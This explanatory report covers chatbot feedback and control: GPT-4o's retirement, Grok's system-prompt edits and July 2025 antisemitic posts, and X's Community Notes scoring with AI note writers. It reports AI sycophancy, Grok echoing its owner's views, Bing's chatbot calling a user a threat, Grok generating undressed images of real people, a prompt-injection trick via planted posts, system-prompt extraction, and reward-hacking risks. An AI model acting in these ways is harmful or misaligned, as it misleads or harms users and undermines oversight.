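During a public question session in late October, users asked more about GPT-4o than about anything else. Altman acknowledged that some people loved the model and that it was harming others. He promised that paying adults could keep using it, at least for now.

Three months later, on January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason, that OpenAI had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. A lawyer for some of the people suing the company credited the lawsuits with the withdrawal.

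The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's appeal. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. If 5% of ChatGPT users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Even 0.1% of all users could mean hundreds of thousands of people a day.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promises and giving too little notice. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to recreate the model. OpenAI still offered developers a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, but on February 17 it withdrew the more recent version that had matched the one in ChatGPT.

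OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time. According to Wu, the campaign posted more around the February retirement than at any other point, including the August protest that had brought the model back.

### Did users' attachment limit OpenAI's control?

OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any time. The campaign by users attached to the model delayed its retirement by 190 days, but during that period the company still decided who could use the model, what they paid and which messages it answered.

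During the delay, OpenAI kept offering a model that Altman had publicly said was harming some users, because other users wanted it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep those other users happy, since they could cancel their subscriptions. A developer in this position is technically able to withdraw a model but may be reluctant to do so, and the reluctance grows as more people depend on the product.

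Users' preferences had a more lasting influence on later models. OpenAI said the feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A general preference for a warmer chatbot could make that much difference to a service of ChatGPT's size, but a few thousand campaigners could not, so the #keep4o campaign was probably not the main reason for these changes.

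OpenAI also returned to the kind of data that had caused trouble in April. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, describes a later memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between answers. LM Arena succeeded Chatbot Arena, whose voters often preferred answers that agreed with mistaken claims about morals and relationships. Tangermann expected the policy to make the models more sycophantic. It could, but by then OpenAI had promised to test for sycophancy before each release, so it had a better chance of noticing the problem.

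OpenAI has continued to adjust its models' tone in both directions. Three days before retiring GPT-4o, it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded", and it later credited user feedback for changes in GPT-5.3 Instant.

### Is ChatGPT still sycophantic?

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, when GPT-5 was replacing GPT-4o. While #keep4o campaigners were calling GPT-5 cold, some Reddit users complained that it agreed with everything. One user with health anxiety said GPT-5 supplied alarming statistics about illness without question and then offered more.

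Both complaints can be true. A chatbot can drop the compliments and still go along with whatever the user wants, and people who judge it by its tone may not notice. Some of the Reddit users tested for this by proposing a business plan they knew was bad, asking the same question from the opposite side, or comparing the answer with another chatbot's. Noshin and colleagues also found that some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted affirmation and said it helped them. For this reason, the researchers argue against trying to eliminate such answers altogether.

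TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a more recent informal test in which a journalist gave ChatGPT five opportunities to flatter or agree. It resisted three times. It rejected the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, advised against quitting a secure job to build an app with no funding or plan, and challenged the journalist's confidence about recognizing AI-generated writing. It was more accommodating on the other two. It agreed only in part that social media had made people happier, but answered "Broadly, yes" when the journalist claimed the opposite in a new chat. Asked to judge the journalist's intelligence from their conversation, it guessed "clearly above average" and explained at length why, before admitting that it had little evidence.

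Five conversations are too few to establish how often ChatGPT flatters people, but they suggest that it now corrects factual errors and bad plans more reliably than it avoids praising the user. The journalist used a new account to keep the results objective, but regular users' accounts may contain months of stored details, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results suggest that such details make a chatbot more likely to agree. The most flattering answer in the test came after the journalist had told ChatGPT about her work.

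## Grok: public posts, user complaints and the owner's corrections

OpenAI learned about ChatGPT's flattery partly from screenshots of private conversations. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also replies publicly on X, where anyone can read its answers, object to them and bring them to the attention of Elon Musk, who owns both xAI and X. In 2025 Musk promised several times to change answers he disliked, and xAI kept rewriting Grok's instructions. In July an update went wrong, and for about 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler.

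### How other people's posts get into an answer

When an X user tags Grok, it bases its answer on xAI's system prompt, the posts in the conversation and what it finds by searching X and the web. In February 2025 Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, described how strangers could exploit these searches. Fabian Stelzer had posted a made-up word, FriedGangliaPartyTrap, next to a disguised request for a haiku. When someone used that word in a question, Grok replied with a haiku praising an AI tool called Glif.

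Most of Grok's replies get little attention. In the spring of 2025, according to *Asking Grok*, the median reply had 44 views and no likes. The replies people complain to Musk about are therefore a tiny and atypical sample of what Grok writes.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025. They found that people often asked Grok to settle political disputes, for example by asking which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent.

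Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, over eight months of 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. But members of both parties were more likely to question Republicans' posts, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Grok's verdicts therefore often went against the party that many of its users supported. When the researchers named the chatbot in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reactions to the fact-checks split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity.

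Grok would get complaints from both sides even if it were always right. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that when Grok gave a clear verdict on requests from January and February 2026, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Either verdict disappoints someone, whether the person who doubted the post or the person who wrote it. Professional fact-checkers can't settle all of these disputes, because they often disagree with one another. In an updated version of Renault and colleagues' study, which Wack and Warren cite, fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, and Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time.

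### Unauthorized changes and Musk's complaints

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours, Grok answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, with discussions of an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who comes from South Africa, often shares such claims. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI called the prompt change unauthorized but didn't identify who had made it.

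Something similar had happened in February, when X users found an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a recently hired employee and removed the instruction. After the May incident, the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and hire a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

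Musk also complained about Grok. In June an X user objected to Grok's answer that right-wing political violence in the United States tends to be more deadly. Several studies support that claim, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Another user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, which Musk has campaigned about.

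A single complaint on X could lead to a change in Grok for every user if Musk agreed with it, whereas a ChatGPT user's negative rating of an answer was one among millions.

### The July update

On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". PolitiFact reports that over the same weekend the company added two instructions to Grok's published prompt: to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users soon saw a change. Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

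The more serious trouble began the next night.

| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 6 or Monday 7 (accounts differ) | xAI adds the instructions about media bias and political incorrectness |
| Monday 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | An update brings old instructions back into use |
| Tuesday 8 | Grok makes antisemitic posts and calls itself "MechaHitler"; xAI suspends its replies |
| Wednesday 9 | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts"; xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
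| Friday 11 | xAI apologizes and publishes its explanation |
| Tuesday 15 | xAI explains two further problems, in Grok 4 |

The bad update was live for about 16 hours, roughly as long as Microsoft's chatbot Tay lasted in 2016. It began at 11 p.m. and ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. xAI said it noticed the problem that morning, so it probably let Grok keep posting for at least three hours after noticing.

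### How xAI explained the posts

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account at length. According to the company, a change to the software around the model had restored some obsolete instructions. To find the harmful ones, staff ran ablations, experiments in which they remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behavior changes. They blamed three instructions:

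- Grok should speak bluntly and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.
- It should work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging, and not repeat what the post already said.

These instructions might do little harm under a post about football, but suppose someone posts an antisemitic joke and another user tags Grok to ask what it thinks. Grok's other rules call for it to object or refuse, but a reply that matches the tone of the conversation, entertains the person asking and adds something new would be another antisemitic joke. The next person to tag Grok would then give it an even more hateful conversation to match. xAI said the instructions had led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

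In his remark about compliance, Musk put more of the blame on users. Some of them did provoke Grok, but Engadget reports that it also made Nazi references without prompting. Users could exploit the instruction to match their tone only because xAI's own software had given it to Grok.

Other evidence supports the idea that Grok picks up hostility from the people it talks to. Migliarini and colleagues used software to search their collection for toxic replies and read all 366 it found, which made up 0.09% of Grok's replies. These usually followed a user asking Grok to play a character or swearing at it. The software found no attacks on people's identity, even though the collection covers July 2025. The collection therefore probably lacks the worst posts of July 8, which X may have deleted before the researchers could collect them. They also collected fewer conversations that month.

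Willison pointed out that the line xAI later blamed, about offending politically correct people, wasn't in any of the prompts the company had published, although it had promised in May to publish its prompts. Outsiders who relied on the published version couldn't have found that line. Willison had initially suspected the published line about politically incorrect claims.

Willison also quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who objected that changing the prompt can't make other companies' models produce Nazi content. If he is right, the prompt may have triggered the posts, but xAI's training had left the model too easy to influence. xAI said the fault lay in the prompt, not the underlying model. It hasn't published details of how it trained Grok, so outsiders can't test that claim.

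### What xAI changed

xAI removed the old code, reorganized the system and published a new prompt. The new version still allowed politically incorrect claims, but only with "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also extended the warning about biased viewpoints from the media to X users, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. If a user demanded a partisan answer or a particular format for a political question, Grok could ignore the demand. xAI was now telling Grok to be more wary of the people whose tone it had been matching.

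Some users objected to the repair, complaining that xAI had lobotomized Grok and calling for the return of "MechaHitler". Other objections came from governments. The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it* reports that a Turkish court ordered a ban on access to Grok that year after the chatbot allegedly insulted President Erdogan and his late mother in answers to users.

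*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) cites the changes to Grok's prompt that week as an example of how quickly a company can alter a chatbot without its users knowing. The prompts for different versions did not always match. When Willison tested Grok 4 on July 11, its prompt still contained a line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had apparently removed from Grok 3's.

### Testing the prompts on 41 political questions

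The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper measured the edits' effect on Grok's politics. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, the connection that programmers use. They supplied the system prompts that xAI had used on X at different dates, which let them approximate earlier versions of the bot and compare their answers.

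The reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On the number of genders, Grok answered "potentially infinite" with the July 8 prompt. With the July 11 prompt, it dismissed that idea and answered that there were two.

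By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, according to a Times passage reprinted by FlowingData, and most of these were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That leaves at most about six unchanged.

A short instruction can therefore change a chatbot's answers on many subjects within a day, but it doesn't let the developer choose the direction of each change. "Politically incorrect" describes an attitude, and the model's training determines how that attitude affects its answers about taxes or abortion. The July 11 prompt also included instructions to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. These may have turned evasive answers into definite ones, some of them left-wing. A developer who wanted particular answers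 could train the model on examples for each subject, but that would take longer and cost more.

The Times also tested a version for businesses that runs without X's instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant in the public bot.

The test couldn't recreate all the conditions on X. Its survey questions were asked without a thread of angry replies, and xAI's published prompts didn't include the instructions the company blamed for July 8. The results are therefore better evidence of the political effect of xAI's deliberate edits than of what caused the Hitler posts. xAI's policy also kept changing after the period the Times measured. On July 15, the company restored an earlier prompt that explicitly allowed politically incorrect answers.

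### Chatbots that read about themselves

The reaction to July 8 soon affected Grok 4, a new model. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. Removing the faulty instructions had stopped the original behavior, but the public record of it was still online, where the new model's searches could reach it. Screenshots of Grok 4's answers could then add to what later searches found.

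xAI dealt with this by adding another instruction, which Willison (2025) reprints. If a question concerned Grok's own identity, behavior or preferences, Grok should not trust what others had written about it and should avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked". This protects Grok from jokes about its name, but it has a cost. Someone who sincerely wants to know what Grok did on July 8 needs an answer based on outside reports, because the company's own description of Grok may leave the incident out.

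Grok 4 also looked up its owner's opinions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model's published reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides despite the one-word limit.

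Reporters from the news agency AFP saw the same pattern when they asked Grok about New York's mayoral election. Grok wrote that a proposal by the candidate Zohran Mamdani might conflict with "Elon's vision". However, SpaceDaily reports that Grok did not mention Musk in most of its answers to AFP.

Willison found no instruction to consult Musk and guessed that the behavior was unintended. The prompt identified xAI as Grok's developer, and Grok had learned that Musk owned xAI, so it searched for his opinions when asked for its own. xAI later gave nearly the same explanation and instructed Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds that xAI was also working on a fix to the model itself. If this account is right, Musk could influence an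 answer just by posting on X, whether or not he intended to.

Microsoft had already faced the problem of a chatbot reading about itself in February 2023, when it added one to its search engine, Bing. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found information about the leak and called him a threat to its security. Other users showed it news reports about the leak, which it called false. Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges, which cut the arguments short but did not stop the chatbot from finding the reports.

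Grok adopted what people had written about it, unlike Bing's chatbot, which rejected what it read about itself. A developer can't fully test either kind of system before release, because some of what it will read is the public's later reaction to it.

### Too little control, or too much for one person?

One interpretation is that xAI could not make Grok do what the company wanted. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it criticized Musk every day. The answers that moved left support this interpretation, as do Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, which xAI says it didn't want.

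The opposing interpretation is that Musk had a great deal of control and used it badly. Most of the changes the Times measured were in the direction he had asked for, and some came within days of his complaints. Quiroz-Gutierrez cautioned that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the new instructions. But Musk had publicly promised to fix particular answers, and at least one of them changed soon afterward, so he probably influenced some of the edits. This interpretation explains the political changes better than the first does, because xAI could move more than half of Grok's political answers to the right by editing a few sentences. The results were imprecise, but the company had not lost control of the chatbot's politics.

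Nobody at xAI appears to have wanted the posts of July 8, but the company identified the instructions responsible within about three days, using experiments it could have run before the update. Trying the new version on a few dozen hostile threads would probably have revealed the problem. xAI either didn't run such tests or tested the wrong things.

Both interpretations partly describe the same weakness, which is that a few lines of text can change every public answer. The owner can get a correction by morning, but an employee acting alone or a software error can change just as much. Careful testing would reduce all of these risks, but the owner would have to wait longer for corrections. The review that xAI promised in May was meant to stop employees from making changes on their own, and it offered little protection against a change that Musk himself wanted.

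### Grok's answers and images in 2026

Later versions of Grok have been harder to judge from a few public replies, because their answers can depend on who is asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on scripted conversations with chatbots from six companies. In each conversation, a fictional user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about a subject such as abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda scored answers about abortion from 0 (strong opposition to legal access) to 10 (strong support).

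Grok 3, tested in February 2026, leaned toward the user's own views. When it took a position, it scored 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3, tested in July, scored between 3.9 and 4.7 with liberals, near the middle of the scale, but still averaged 0.83 with strong conservatives. If refusals count as neutral, the overall averages were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so measuring only the average would have shown little change.

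Timoneda couldn't tell whether xAI intended the shift, though it fits Musk's stated politics. The shift makes public complaints a poor guide for correcting Grok, because a liberal and a conservative can post genuine screenshots of contradictory answers. Musk could change the answer in one screenshot without learning what Grok told other users.

The same study is somewhat reassuring about July 8. Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism in all of the scripted conversations, even when the user was sympathetic to it and pressed for a different answer. But each conversation was with a single user, so the results don't show how the model would behave in a public thread full of other people's antisemitic posts. The model still softened its position on climate change for skeptics and sided with them outright in about a quarter of its answers to them, although it firmly supported the scientific consensus when it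 had no information about the user.

xAI's model now also writes text that other AI systems use as a source. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) reports that AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. Its article on an Ohio abortion law introduces the governor who signed it as a "longstanding pro-life advocate", where Wikipedia describes the signing neutrally. Grokipedia has not reviewed users' proposed edits since around April 2026, so a reader who spots a slanted sentence there has little chance of getting it corrected.

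The most serious conflict of 2026 began in late December 2025, when large numbers of users started tagging Grok under other people's photos and asking it to show those people undressed or in bikinis. Grok often complied, and some of the photos showed children. The people in the photos could object only after the edited images had appeared in public.

Britain's media regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations in January. The Commission began formal proceedings on January 26, and that same day Musk posted a picture of people in swimwear, labeled "Grok 2025", and another of the same people covered up, labeled "Grok 2026 (RIP)". He added that it was hard to get moderation "just right". Newsbeast's *Η ανάρτηση του Μασκ ως απάντηση στις έρευνες* (2026), a Greek news report, interpreted the post as a complaint that the new restrictions on Grok went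 too far.

Despite that complaint, X kept some restrictions. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) reports that X now limits image editing to paying subscribers, and that X says it blocks edits that put real people in swimwear or underwear where local law forbids them. How well this rule protects the person in a photo therefore still depends on local law. Three teenagers sued xAI in California in March, saying that Grok had produced explicit images of them.

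## Community Notes and OpenAI's public consultation: rules for combining disagreement

Musk could choose which complaints about Grok to act on, but X uses a published formula for disputes about misleading posts. Users write and rate short corrections called Community Notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank chatbot answers, compared their rankings with its own written rules, and decided internally which rules to change.

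### How X scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Contributors rate one another's notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Twitter originally approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favorable, so a large group from one political side could get a note approved by itself. In February 2022, Twitter switched to a "bridging" rule based on agreement between people with opposing views.

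Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the rule, which they developed at Twitter. A model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is a baseline for how readily people in general rate notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line. If both are on the same side of zero, their product raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the rating.
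- $i_n$ is the note's general helpfulness, the part of its ratings that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. This is the note's score.

X's software estimates all these numbers together by searching for values that come close to reproducing the ratings people have given. Two people who rate the same notes alike get similar positions. X doesn't ask contributors about their politics, but Li and Bakker (2026) point out in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative positions mostly belong to people on the left and positive ones to people on the right.

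Under the 2022 thresholds, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear below the post. A score of −0.08 or less marks it as not helpful, and anything in between leaves it labeled "needs more ratings".

Suppose the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and the model has placed left-wing raters at −1 and right-wing raters at 1. Three notes receive these invented ratings:

| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
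|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 90 of 90 | 32 of 40 | 60 of 60 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 10 | 32 of 40 | No ratings |
| Helpful ratings overall | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Note's position | −0.50 | 0 | −0.58 |
| **Score** | **0.20** | **0.50** | **0.12** |

X shows only note B, although note A has 26 more helpful ratings. The old 84% rule would have approved A and C and rejected B.

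To predict note A's ratings, the model has to give it a score halfway between the two sides' averages of 1 and 0, minus the baseline, which is 0.20. The model then attributes the left's unanimous support to a shared viewpoint. Another thousand helpful ratings from the left wouldn't change the score. In ordinary preference training, every win raises an answer's score regardless of who voted for it.

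Note C has no opponents, but it still fails because the software penalizes large values. The penalty is $0.15\,i_n^2$ for helpfulness and only $0.03\,f_n^2$ for position. Many combinations of the two could explain why the left liked note C, and the one with the smallest total penalty attributes five-sixths of the effect to position. A note gets substantial credit for general helpfulness only after people on both sides have supported it.

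The original version also screened raters. After fitting the model once, it excluded people whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This rule and a test of the notes that raters had written together removed about half of the raters. Like Meta's filter for trolls, the screening could exclude people who sincerely disagreed along with those who had bad judgment.

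### Did bridging produce better notes?

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. People who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Both Republicans and Democrats also found the bridging notes more helpful, Republicans by about 10 percentage points and Democrats by about 3. A second survey in April 2022 found a smaller reduction in agreement, 26%, but it included notes that scored too low for public display.

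In live A/B tests, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. These tests compared notes with no notes, so they don't show how much bridging contributed to the drop.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared notes from before and after the switch. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 of them and scored the later notes higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

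Contributors' behavior changed more clearly. Their estimated positions became less sharply divided into two camps, even among people who had been active before the switch, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that X's incentives may have contributed. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome, and spotting an obvious flaw in a note is easier than checking its sources. Other changes on the platform could also explain these trends.

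Helpful notes are often accurate. In research cited by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at X, 97% of the notes examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But the formula measures agreement and has no separate test for accuracy, so it can reject an accurate note if one side dislikes the conclusion.

### Why most notes never appear

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* examined about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X had shown 8.9% of the human-written notes and 18.0% of the AI-written notes. Most of the rest were still pending.

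Even successful notes often arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier figures showing that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note displayed one, on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving at that rate, about 5% would still be to come after 26 hours. R Street Institute found a median wait of about six hours for a verdict, but it counted from when someone wrote the note, not from when the misleading post appeared.

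Some notes have too few ratings. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten, the effective minimum for display. Others have plenty of ratings, but from only one side. R Street Institute classified 7,040 of the roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes as short of ratings, which implies that a filter for one-sided support had blocked the other two-thirds. Recruiting more raters would mainly help the notes that are short of ratings.

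A rule that requires agreement between opponents is likely to fail most often on the subjects where they disagree most. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation had failed to win enough agreement. The group itself selected the notes behind that figure.

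X may also be looking for agreement between the wrong groups. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings with two lines of disagreement instead of one. The first matched the left-right divide. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. X's model could give two conservatives the same position even if only one of them trusts health agencies, and so miss the significance of their agreeing on a note.

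Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those most divisive on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since the two-line model also gave them low scores. Adding the second line would let X see this disagreement, but X would still have to decide whether a note needs support across it. Requiring support across both lines could leave even more notes unpublished.

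Bridging also makes it easier for one side to block a note than to publish one. In the example above, 14 more unfavorable ratings from the right would reduce note B's score from 0.50 to just under 0.40. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that urged its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had already qualified for display, but lost that status within about a day. The article doesn't establish that the campaign caused this, though it reports at least twenty similar appeals.

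Reversals are common even without evidence of a campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of notes that initially qualified later disappeared. In simulations described in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a small fraction of poor raters could keep helpful notes from ever appearing.

### AI writers trained on the raters' verdicts

X has responded to the shortage of timely notes mainly by letting AI write them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed this with several members of X's staff in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. People would still do all the rating, and their ratings would also train the AI writers. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft and use these predictions to estimate the note's bridging score. It would reward the AI writer for a high score, so the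 writer should gain little from pleasing only one side.

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the company's own system, the Community Writer:

1. X collects posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether a claim is true. A model predicts which of these posts could earn a published note.
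2. Two versions of Grok research each post and draft notes. X trained one of them on data about what raters had previously found helpful.
3. Other models reject drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or unlikely to win approval.
4. Human contributors rate the notes that remain. The system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

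In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of the ratings. The number of notes shown each day has risen 86% since AI writers joined. People had proposed no note on 42% of the posts with a published note, so much of the AI's work added coverage. R Street Institute found that people kept contributing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month through March.

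Li and Bakker tested an AI writer of their own between November 2025 and January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Among politically neutral raters, the AI notes did about 10 percentage points better. They also did better among raters on the left and right, though by a smaller margin on the right. However, X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. The penalty in X's formula keeps scores lower when there are few ratings.

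AI writers may be better at wording a correction than at judging whether a post needs one. In R Street Institute's data, half of the unfavorable ratings for AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed. One note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. On political subjects, X published 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human ones, which suggests that neutral wording can help notes get some of the agreement that human writers fail to get.

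Training on verdicts brings back the risk of reward hacking. Li and colleagues warned that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that are false, or bland ones that offend nobody. Miller and colleagues' evaluation measured display rates, speed and the use of raters' time, but not accuracy. Without regular checks by people who don't contribute to the training data, X could mistake more persuasive notes for more accurate ones.

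AI has also concentrated note writing among a few contributors. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. An earlier count by Columbia Journalism Review had put the share of eight such accounts at 5–10% a day. Indicator described a shift of power to a small group of hobbyists and researchers. But X's own company was the largest contributor in June, when the Community Writer had a 52% share. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, replied that people clearly valued the AI notes.

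Human raters can still reject anything the Community Writer proposes, but X now writes most of the published notes and sets the formula that scores them. Outsiders can check how X uses this power because it publishes the ratings and the scoring code. According to a public comment released by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, X tested a new scoring method in November 2025 in response to criticism that notes were slow.

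### OpenAI asks the public about its rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its rules, the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their native language.

Without reading the rules, each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four answers to each request, three written to represent different opinions and one by GPT-4o. They also explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

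OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main differences were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so the model may have favored popular answers even where the written rules were vague. OpenAI also chose the requests. People who agree on four particular answers may still disagree on a general rule that would produce them.

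OpenAI tried two methods of turning the rankings into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

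OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief news summary, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they wanted.

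There were good reasons not to let the rankings decide everything. A participant who likes a persuasive political message may not consider what happens if someone requests a million of them, each tailored to a different voter. Reviewers could consider this risk and whether a model could reliably recognize a user's intentions. But they worked for the company that would have to build the product and would profit from it, and participants had no vote on how to balance those concerns.

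The consultation also focused on preferences that most participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It therefore helped OpenAI find places where its rules differed from a broad public view, but offered no general method for deciding between two groups that want opposite things.

### Why no voting rule solves the problem

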